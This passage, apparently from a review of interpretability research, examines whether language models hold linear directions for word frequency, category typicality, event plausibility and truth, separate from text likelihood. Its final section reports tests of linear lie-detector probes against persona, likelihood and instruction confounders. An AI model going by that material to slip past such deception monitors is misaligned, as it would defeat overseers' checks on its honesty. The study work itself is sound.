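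The derivation also makes the frequency direction less surprising. Any model with a softmax output layer has a direction for average log probability, and in a well-trained model that direction will be close to a direction for frequency. This argument doesn't apply to typicality or moral goodness, so a frequency direction is no reason to expect a direction for either.

### Frequency in the hidden states

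Kobayashi and colleagues also compared b with BERT-base's activations just before the normalisation layer adds b. The average absolute cosine was 0.08, and they concluded that the frequency bias does not exist in the hidden states (the activations inside the model) before the prediction head, the final block that produces the probabilities. This is plausible for a model with a bias, because if b supplies the same default everywhere, earlier layers only need to represent what the context adds.

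However, 0.08 is more than twice what chance would give. BERT-base's activations have 768 numbers, and the average absolute cosine between two random vectors of that size is about 0.03. Cosine also ignores length. If an activation were ten times as long as b, a cosine of 0.08 would add or remove 80 per cent as much of the frequency component as b contributes.

More recent models make the 2023 conclusion look specific to the models it came from. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, fitted the logarithm of token frequency to the output embeddings of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. A single direction d explained between 75 and 92 per cent of the variance. They then split the final activation y into a multiple of d and a perpendicular remainder:

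y = λd + y_context

P(w | context) ∝ p(w)^λ · L(w)

where p(w) is approximately the token's frequency and L(w) is the contribution of the remainder. When λ is 1, frequency has its full weight. When λ is 0, the direction contributes nothing, and a negative λ penalises common tokens.

The value of λ is lower when the context is more informative. It was higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the". Over 200 Wikipedia passages, it started high and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. In Llama-3.1-70B it eventually became negative. A fixed bias could not produce these changes, since it adds the same amount at every token. Liu and colleagues note that modern models often omit the bias, in which case the frequency component has to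 come from the hidden states. The small effect of removing b from the larger GPT-2 models was perhaps an early sign that hidden states can supply this component.

Some of the evidence is causal. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified individual neurons that move a model's predictions toward or away from the token frequencies. Liu and colleagues intervened on the direction, multiplying λ by 0.65 at every token while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1,536 school maths problems. This reduced wrong answers by 14.3 per cent, or about 27 problems, while equally large changes along a random direction only made the results worse. However, 0.65 was the best of several values they tried on the same problems, which exaggerates the benefit. They repeated the search on nine models, and the improvement was statistically significant in only two.

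Even setting λ to zero may not remove the effect of frequency on the output, because the remainder, though perpendicular to d, can still make common tokens more likely.

### Robins and penguins

Tests of category typicality start from human ratings, called norms. In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published norms for several hundred items in categories such as bird, fruit and furniture. In her study, 209 English speakers rated how good an example each item was of its category. The phrase "good example" might let ideals influence the answers, as it may have done in GPT-4's prototype ratings.

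*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) compared Rosch's typicality ratings with the probability that models gave to "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for 564 other items. The rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.41. A second test used an invented property and measured how much "Robins can dax" raised the probability of "All birds can dax". After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to repeat phrases, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.45. On the first test, a program that only counted sequences of up to five words had the lowest correlation, but it was close to those of several of the smaller neural models. Some of the apparent sensitivity to typicality may therefore come from memorized phrases.

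Misra and colleagues put the item first to keep its frequency out of the score. Bayes' rule shows why the order matters:

log P(item | category) = log P(category | item) + log P(item) − log P(category)

The last term is constant within one category, so scoring each bird by the probability of its name given "bird" adds the frequency of that name to the score. Because "chicken" is a far more common word than "robin", this score would favour chickens even though most people consider robins the better example.

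Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) tried both orders with BERT in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*. They used Rosch's ratings and two newer British sets by Morrow and Duffy, one from younger adults and one from older adults. The table gives the average rank correlation with each set.

| Score | Younger adults | Older adults | Rosch |
|---|---|---|---|
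| Frequency of the item's name | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the category given the item | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the item given the category | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Similarity of hidden states, with word senses separated | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Frequency barely correlates with Rosch's ratings but correlates moderately with Morrow and Duffy's newer ones. The score that includes item frequency does better on the newer ratings and worse on Rosch's, as expected if frequency influenced the score. Renner and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the rating tasks, since Rosch's participants judged sentences and Morrow and Duffy's judged pairs of words. Both explanations could be partly right.

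The last row gives correlations for hidden states after separating the senses of words such as "orange", which can be a fruit or a colour. These correlations are still below 0.5, but people's ratings are an imperfect standard. For items in both collections, Rosch's ratings correlate at only 0.66 with those of the younger British adults and 0.57 with those of the older ones.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the first of Misra and colleagues' tests on groups of 50 variants of each model, made by randomly switching off some of the model's neurons. The correlations remained but were weaker than with single models. Roberts and colleagues also found no correlation between an item's typicality and how often it appeared in BERT's training text.

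These early models are small by current standards, but larger ones have not clearly done better on geometric tests. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of 1,049 items from three classic sets of ratings with those of their category names, using cosine similarity. The similarities correlated with human typicality ratings at 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, a simple word-embedding method from 2013, and at 0.12 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures are for input embeddings, before any layer has processed the words. Correlations were generally weaker still for hidden states at the layer that best sorted items into categories. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the same pattern in recent work, with hidden states that group items much as people do but only weakly reflect which members are typical.

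This is weak evidence against a typicality direction, because cosine similarity uses every dimension at once. One direction could track typicality closely and still have little effect on a cosine computed over thousands of dimensions. Word frequency is one likely source of interference. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found that distances between embeddings in two models increasingly reflected word frequency as training went on. A cosine between "robin" and "bird" may therefore partly measure how common the two words are.

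Asking the model directly for typicality ratings gives much better results. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, the model's typicality scores agreed with one person's ratings more closely than two people's ratings agreed with each other. Individual ratings are noisy, so an average of many people's ratings would also do better than a single person's, and the result doesn't mean GPT-4 is a better judge than people. But the information that produced its scores must have been in its activations, even if a simple cosine would have missed it.

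Sentence probabilities also identify the more typical example more accurately when the difference in typicality is large. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the examples of a category that Italian speakers named most and least readily, testing which one a model assigned a higher probability in the sentence "X is a type of Y". Accuracy was higher for pairs with a wide gap in how readily people named them. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) extends the study of typicality to actions within moral categories, where typicality and goodness are hard to separate because a clearer case of cruelty is usually a worse act.

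### What people leave unsaid

People rarely write down what everyone already knows, which weakens the link between text probability and typicality. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) illustrates this reporting bias by noting that "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe". Roberts and colleagues make a similar point about the typicality tests, since hardly anyone has a reason to say "A sparrow is a bird". Misra and colleagues cite a study in which parents talking to young children tended to use adjectives to describe atypical features of things.

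*The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes reporting bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In large text collections, writers mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. The colours they did mention for objects of the first kind were also, on most measures, a worse guide to the objects' real colour.

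Larger models partly overcome reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects. PaLM and GPT-3 matched human answers much more closely than smaller models, so their judgements of typical colour cannot simply reflect how often two words occur together.

The missing word in "a ___ banana" shows how token frequency, text likelihood and typicality differ. "Green" has a higher token frequency than "yellow" in English. It may also have a higher likelihood in this phrase, since a writer has less reason to mention that a banana is yellow. But yellow is the typical colour of a banana, however often people write it. Token frequency contributes to likelihood by an amount that depends on λ, but neither determines typicality.

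Finding a direction for one of these quantities is therefore no evidence that the others have one. Steering a model along its frequency direction would favour commas and words like "the", but there is no reason to expect the model to also describe more typical birds or more ordinary behaviour. To find a typicality direction, researchers would need items that differ in typicality but have equally common names and appear in equally likely sentences. For events, they would also have to control for plausibility. They would then have to fit a direction to the hidden states and steer along it, which none of these tests against human ratings did.

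## Probable, improbable and impossible events

Researchers have come closer to finding a typicality direction for events than for birds or furniture. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched 11 language models for directions that separate ordinary events from unusual ones, and unusual events from impossible ones. They sorted events into four "modal categories", which describe whether something could happen, and illustrated them with ways to chill a drink.

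| Category | Meaning | Chilling a drink with |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | ice |
| Improbable | Possible but not commonplace | snow |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature, but could happen in a world with other laws | fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any world, because of a basic conceptual error | yesterday |

Probable, improbable and impossible events differ in plausibility. The simplest way to test whether a model distinguishes them is to check which of two sentences it gives the higher probability. Earlier studies that did this had mixed results.

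### Where sentence probability fails

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, gave a higher probability to a plausible sentence than to the same sentence with the roles swapped. When the swap made the event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models did so in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs. When both events were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they gave the likelier event a higher probability in only 74 to 84 per cent of pairs, while people's average ratings favoured it in 95 per cent. The second task is harder partly because the events differ less. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's plausibility ratings for the two sentences were 0.78 apart in the first kind of pair and 0.38 apart in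 the second. Sentence probability was therefore less reliable for the contrast between likely and unlikely events, which is closer to typicality.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, pointed out that the possible sentence in such tests usually also describes a typical event. They separated possibility from typicality, and both from how closely the key word relates to the rest of the sentence. One set of sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A guest could discover a cure, though it would be unusual, and a medication could not, but "medication" is more closely related to the rest of the sentence. On pairs like this, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Size did not help, as accuracy never rose above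 chance during training in any of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

In both studies, the impossible sentences have a lifeless object doing something that only a person or animal can do, and Lepori and colleagues class such sentences as inconceivable. Neither study compared an improbable event, such as chilling a drink with snow, with a physically impossible one, such as chilling it with fire. Their results therefore don't settle whether language models confuse the impossible with the unlikely. Michaelov and colleagues showed that output probabilities can be higher for nonsense than for an unusual event when the nonsense is on topic.

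Sentence probability can also mislead when the context leads a reader to expect something odd. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) used sentences from reading experiments in which a character, Mary, digs a hole with a shovel or a fork. If the text has introduced Mary as a surprising person, people tend to find "fork" easier to process than "shovel". In nine Llama and Qwen models, "fork" was more likely after this introduction than after one that made Mary seem boring, but "shovel" was still the more likely word. Liu, Oh and Demberg explain that there are endless odd tools Mary might use. Suppose a model gives 100 of them a probability of 0.7 per cent each and gives "shovel" 20 per cent. Mary is then 3.5 times as likely to use an odd tool as a shovel, although each odd tool is much less likely than a shovel. The probability of one wording is therefore a poor measure of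 how likely the model makes that kind of event.

### Building the vectors

Lepori and colleagues examined the models' internal representations instead. They started with minimal pairs that Hu, Sosa and Ullman had written for research on human judgement. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that determine the category. For example, "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" is impossible, and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" is inconceivable. Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimated that sentences from the four categories appear about equally often in large text collections, so a model could not easily use frequency to tell the categories apart.

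For each pair, Lepori and colleagues recorded the activation at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs. They call the result a modal difference vector. It is a difference of means that is not rescaled to length 1. Because both sentences in a pair share a topic, such as baking a cake, the topic mostly cancels out.

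The researchers built six vectors, one for each pair of categories. To choose a layer for each vector, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the sentence pairs and tested it on the rest. To classify a new sentence pair, they projected both sentences onto the vector and checked which projection was larger.

Sentences matched for frequency in text still differ in likelihood, since models tend to assign higher probability to sentences about probable events than to those about improbable events, and the lowest to those about impossible events. Likelihood is therefore a confounder in these pairs, and a difference of means will pick it up. Showing that the vectors represent more than likelihood requires sentences that are plausible but unlikely under the model, or implausible but likely.

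### Comparing the vectors with probability

Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors on three other datasets and compared them with three alternatives. The first was sentence probability, calculated by adding the log-probabilities of the tokens. The second used principal components computed from Wikipedia text, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The third used random vectors. For each contrast, they chose the best component or random vector with the same procedure they had used to choose layers, so a lucky choice of layer cannot explain an advantage for the modal difference vectors.

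Five of the models, from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, have at least 2 billion parameters. Averaged across these five, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every contrast in the new datasets, sometimes by a wide margin, and also beat the other two methods. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports that the vectors distinguished even improbable events from impossible ones with roughly 85 per cent accuracy.

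One of the datasets contains the sentences Michaelov and colleagues used, including pairs such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence with "microscope" in place of "traveler". Probability systematically favoured the wrong sentence in these pairs, but the modal difference vectors reliably identified the right one. This is the best evidence that the models represent plausibility beyond output likelihood, because vectors that tracked only likelihood would have favoured the wrong sentences too. It also largely resolves the dispute, since Michaelov and colleagues were right that these probabilities are unreliable, but the activations contain information that the probabilities do not reflect.

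Principal components also did well on these pairs but failed on pairs with swapped roles, such as the teacher and the laptop. Sentence probability and the modal difference vectors did best on the swapped pairs, but only the modal difference vectors did well on both kinds of pair.

The comparison favours the vectors in one respect, because Lepori and colleagues fitted them to labelled examples of each contrast, whereas sentence probability was not fitted to any. Success on new datasets makes this less of a concern, but those datasets don't test every contrast equally. Only one, by Goulding and colleagues, includes both improbable and impossible events, and none includes both impossible and inconceivable ones. The pairs for which sentence probability is misleading all compare an improbable event with an inconceivable one. No comparable test opposed likelihood to plausibility for probable and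 improbable events, the contrast closest to typicality.

Results were worse and less consistent in the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In these models, sentence probability distinguished probable from inconceivable sentences better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues fitted the vectors to sentences that treat an abstract thing as concrete, like the sigh, then tested them on sentences that treat an object as alive, like the laptop. They conclude that no single direction in the smaller models reliably covers both errors. The 2 billion threshold is approximate. Four of the six models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so their age and training data may explain part of the gap.

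### The order in which the distinctions appear

The contrasts do not all become readable at once. Lepori and colleagues compared models of different sizes, successive layers within the larger models, and saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. The order was the same each time:

1. Inconceivable events against all the others
2. Probable against impossible
3. Probable against improbable
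4. Improbable against impossible

Coarse distinctions appear in smaller models, earlier layers and earlier stages of training than fine ones, such as the distinction between improbable and impossible events. Children, especially younger ones, often struggle with that distinction too.

The training result is weaker evidence about plausibility itself than the tests on misleading pairs. It uses only the original minimal pairs, in which likelihood and plausibility tend to agree, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman had already found the same order over training in the likelihoods themselves. The training result also comes from a single model. The effect of model size is a better sign that the vectors track something other than likelihood, because the vectors improved with size while the likelihoods did not change much.

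There are many kinds of impossibility, and one direction may not capture them all. The vectors did transfer from violations of physical laws to violations of biological laws, such as a person about to be born with two wings. Logical impossibility is a separate kind, which Lee (2026) studied in *When Language Describes the Impossible* by testing Gemma 3 4B on 85 sentences based on 17 philosophical cases, including a square circle and the sentence "This sentence is false". A linear probe separated coherent sentences from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Chance is 0.5, and a classifier that used only sentence length reached 0.54.

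The model's own answers were much cruder. It labelled 58 of the 85 sentences paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee warns that the probe does not show that the model has a single concept of impossibility or that the direction plays a causal role. All the coherent sentences were controls written to accompany the puzzles, so the probe may have learned to recognise some other feature of the controls. Even if it found a direction for logical coherence, that direction could differ from the one that separates snow from fire.

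### Cloud cleaning and five years without sleep

Researchers assigned the labels used so far, but people often disagree about whether an event is impossible or just very unlikely. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested whether the vectors could predict the share of people who would choose each category for a given sentence. They projected every sentence onto three vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable) and used the projections as inputs to a logistic regression. For each sentence's prediction, they fitted the regression to all the other sentences in the dataset.

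Three vectors are enough because of how differences of means add up. If every item has a version in each category and μ is a category's average activation, then at any one layer

(μ_probable − μ_improbable) + (μ_improbable − μ_impossible) = μ_probable − μ_impossible

The other three vectors are sums of the neighbouring ones in the same way, so they would add no new information at that layer.

The next table gives examples from Goulding and colleagues' dataset, in which adults judged whether each event was possible. The predictions use Gemma-2-9B.

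| Someone is about to… | Share of people answering "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

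The vectors closely match people's answers, though they overestimate how plausible it is to stay awake for five years. The sleep examples are especially informative because the sentences differ only in the unit of time. "Hours", "days" and "years" are all common words, and the unit makes the event impossible only in combination with the number and with staying awake.

The last column gives the regression's predictions, not the probability of each sentence. A regression with little useful information predicts something close to the average answer every time. The nearly constant values therefore mean that sentence probability is a poor guide to what people consider possible, not that Gemma assigns all six sentences the same probability.

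Lepori and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, but the overall results are consistent with them. Across three datasets, the vectors generally predicted people's answers better than sentence probability, principal components or random vectors did. The regression used three numbers per sentence from the vectors but only one from sentence probability. The principal components and random vectors also supplied three, so the number of inputs cannot explain the whole advantage.

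The vectors also helped to predict which sentences people would disagree about. Brown University gives the example of cleaning the floor with a hat, which some people may consider impossible and others only improbable. Michael Lepori, who led the work, describes cases in which both people's answers and the models' predictions were split about evenly between two categories.

Removing any one of the three projections worsened predictions for the dataset in which people chose among all four categories. Plausibility may therefore involve several directions rather than a single scale from ordinary to absurd. For datasets in which people chose between only two options, removing one projection made no significant difference.

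### Steering and the gap to typicality

Lepori and colleagues also steered the models with the vectors to test whether the models use them. They wrote 30 sentence openings, such as "Someone measured the furniture using a", and had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B complete them with a vector, multiplied by five, added to the activations. When they steered toward impossible events, Gemma's completions included "telescope" and "microscope". When they steered toward improbable events, one of Gemma's completions described protecting a garden with a "giant inflatable".

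Other completions did not match the intended category. When steered toward inconceivable events, Llama completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer", "bat" and "club", all of which are possible. When steered toward impossible events, it produced a sentence in which someone beat a drum with a "French", which is ungrammatical rather than impossible.

The quantitative evidence is also weak. Lepori and colleagues measured how unlikely the steered completions were according to the unsteered model. Completions became less likely as the steering moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable events, but almost any strong push on a model's activations makes its output less likely, and they report no comparison with random vectors of the same size. A vector between more distant categories is probably also longer, so multiplying every vector by five would disturb the model more for inconceivable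 events than for improbable ones. Because they measured success by likelihood, the experiment cannot show that the vectors control plausibility independently of likelihood. They reasonably call this evidence preliminary.

There is stronger evidence that a plausibility direction can influence output, but that direction overlaps with one for logical validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compares steering vectors for plausibility with steering vectors for logical validity (whether a conclusion follows from its premises, however believable it is). At layers where steering effectively controlled the models' judgements, the two kinds of vector had cosines of 0.48 to 0.64 with each other, and much closer to zero with vectors for two other concepts. These were late layers, where the vectors might partly represent a favourable answer, whether "valid" or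 "plausible". Still, a plausibility direction can be readable and affect output without being separable from a direction for another property.

Probability and typicality differ, so a direction that distinguishes probable from improbable events would not quite be a typicality direction, even if it were fully separable from goodness. Being struck by lightning on a golf course is improbable, but it is a typical lightning accident. Someone will almost certainly buy a purple car this week, but purple is not a typical colour for a car. Probability and typicality often go together in short sentences about everyday tasks, so a vector fitted to such sentences could reflect either.

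The vectors could also reflect goodness, because ordinary ways of doing a task are often sensible and safe, while strange ways may be wasteful or dangerous. Lepori and colleagues do not report balancing the sentences for how good the acts are, although the paper's fourth study correlates the vectors with human ratings that include emotional valence. To separate plausibility from moral goodness, researchers would need pairs in which the improbable act is sometimes the better one, such as returning a lost wallet with extra money inside.

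## Telling what is true from what is likely

Truth and likelihood tend to go together because people mostly write things they believe, and many of those things are true. After "The city of Paris is in", the most likely country is also the correct one. A probe trained on true and false statements could therefore track likelihood and still classify well. Researchers have found several ways to separate the two, and they have tested this pair more directly than any other pair relevant to typicality and goodness.

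### When the likely ending is false

The simplest way to separate a statement's truth from its likelihood is to add the word "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", France is still the most likely country, but it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of statements with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave them. For affirmative statements, the correlation was 0.85 for the locations of cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary, but for the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore do well on the affirmative statements and worse than chance on the negated ones.

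Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset unrelated to factual truth, made of 10,000 pieces of text that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes fitted to this dataset classified the affirmative Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones, as expected of probes that detect likelihood.

Truth probes did much better, and neither likelihood nor surface wording can explain their results. Difference-of-means probes fitted to affirmative and negated statements about cities classified negated statements about Spanish vocabulary with accuracies of 0.96 in the 13B model and 0.99 in the 70B model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated this transfer with a classifier given only the wording of the statements, and its accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. Probes fitted to comparisons of numbers ("larger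 than" and "smaller than") also classified the affirmative Spanish statements with accuracies above 0.95, although the two kinds of sentence have little in common.

The causal evidence is less clear, since intervening with the likelihood direction also worked well, with the score of .70 mentioned earlier. But Marks and Tegmark intervened only on affirmative Spanish statements, for which truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95, so making a false statement look more likely could have much the same effect as making it look more true. Results from the 70B model do suggest a difference. The likelihood direction scored .68 at turning false into true but only .27 at turning true into false, whereas a truth direction from affirmative and negated statements scored .81 and .95. Repeating the interventions on negated statements would have been a better test.

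### What "not" does to a truth direction

Probes fitted only to affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but reverses when the statement is negated.

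Going from false to true therefore moves the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A difference of means fitted only to affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P. How well it works on negated statements depends on the inner product

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is shorter than t_G, the probe still ranks true statements above false ones. If they are the same length, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones. The formula gives Vicidomini's cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated truth directions when t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G and perpendicular to it.

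Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, then tested them on topics left out of the fitting. The general direction accurately classified both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but misclassified nearly all negated ones. Two dimensions seemed to be enough, since adding statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no third major direction.

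They describe t_P in terms of grammar, but it also points toward the likelier statement, which is the true one without "not" and usually the false one with it. A direction for likelihood would behave the same way, as would one for what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. Negation reverses all of these together, so the experiment does not distinguish them. Separating t_G from t_P may amount to separating truth from something close to likelihood.

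The balance between the two directions changes across the model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent and t_G about 9 per cent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. As the formula predicts, probes fitted to affirmative statements classified negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and then recovered. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were at first opposite, then perpendicular and finally aligned.

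The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of processing. Early layers represent something like association, and later layers compute the effect of "not". This is a good reason to compare typicality and goodness directions at many layers, since two properties that look entangled at one layer might be separate at another.

Even t_G is a simplification. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable much later for arithmetic and for statements that require counting through a list than for simple facts. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the geometry enough that probes fitted to bare statements transferred poorly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites, so one direction cannot fully capture both.

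### Why a text predictor would learn truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a network trained only to predict text could learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

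They demonstrate this in a toy world where every training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Otherwise, both are random.

Suppose a model has memorized every correct attribute and now has to predict the second one. If it ignores whether the first pair was correct, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly over all the attributes. If it uses that information, it can be nearly certain after a correct pair and spread its probability evenly after an incorrect one. With very many attributes, the average saving in prediction loss is

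H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are, so the benefit is small but not zero in a mostly truthful text collection.

The simplest version of their network has one attention layer followed by a normalisation layer. It detects truth by cancellation:

1. The token for France's capital contributes two vectors, one that subtracts the subject itself and one that adds its correct attribute, Paris.
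2. The attribute token does the reverse. "Paris" adds the vector for the subject it belongs to and subtracts its own.
3. If the pair is correct, the four vectors cancel. If the attribute is "Rome", they don't, because "Rome" adds the vector for Italy's capital and subtracts Rome.
4. Normalisation rescales every activation to the same length. With no leftover vectors, the rest of the activation takes up a larger share of that length, which makes the next prediction more confident.

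A small calculation shows why this produces a truth direction. Let the four vectors be perpendicular with length 1, and let the activation also have a component of length 1 that is the same in every example. In a true example, only this shared component remains, so its length after normalisation is 1. In a false example, the leftovers have a squared length of 4, so normalisation shrinks the shared component to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A threshold on the shared component between 0.45 and 1 therefore separates true examples from false ones. Before normalisation, no direction could separate them, because the shared component was 1 in both cases and the leftovers pointed in a different direction for each false pair.

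When the embeddings and attention were trainable and 99 per cent of the examples were true, the network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. At first, it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the network began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple English sentences went through the same two phases.

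A network can thus learn truth because knowing it helps predict text, and still represent it as a distinct variable. After a false pair, the correct attribute is no more likely than any other, even though the network has memorized it. But in the toy model, "true" only means "the attribute that usually follows this subject". The model therefore explains how a network could separate truth from the likelihood of the next token, but doesn't explain how it could separate truth from what people usually say.

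How well the explanation fits real models is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether false event mentions cluster in about 2,900 news articles, where annotators had marked 2.1 per cent of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators marked an event as false when the article presented it as not having happened, such as the injury in "no one was injured", so the result may only show that negated events cluster. A test on Llama 3 8B is more convincing. The correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones, and steering the model toward truth raised its probability again.

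### Truth against likelihood, persona and instructions

Negated statements separate truth from likelihood in short, isolated sentences, but in conversation more properties vary along with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther. The assistant's true reply was more likely than the persona's false one in 83.1 per cent of pairs, so likelihood is a confounder for any probe fitted to such replies.

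They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, along with a version of one of them that they had adapted to chat. Each of their three tests sets truth against a different confounder:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and most of the earlier answers are wrong. By the last question, the false answer is the likelier one in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the reply free to agree or disagree with Nora, so the true answer contradicts the persona without breaking an instruction.
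- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and demands square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A high score means the probe ranked true answers above false ones, and a probe that tracked only the confounder would score 0. The last column comes from a further test in which the assistant's and the persona's replies both follow the same persona prompt.

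| What the probe was fitted to | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (logistic regression) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful (principal components) | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
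| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.325 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.655 |
| New probe, with forced-opposite questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

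The plain-text truth probe scored 0.982 on the likelihood test, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's conclusion that such a direction does not just represent likelihood. The probe fitted to honesty instructions scored 0.399, so it failed to detect truth. This is not strong evidence that it tracks likelihood, because a probe that did would have scored much closer to 0.

On the compliance test, the same truth probe scored 0.070, so it nearly always ranked "[11]" above "(13)". Likelihood probably doesn't explain this, since it had little effect on the probe in the quiz. Perhaps the direction represents correctness more broadly, and the wrong brackets count as a worse error than the wrong sum. Of the earlier probes, only the one based on "Are you being deceptive?" scored above chance on compliance, and it got the persona test completely backwards.

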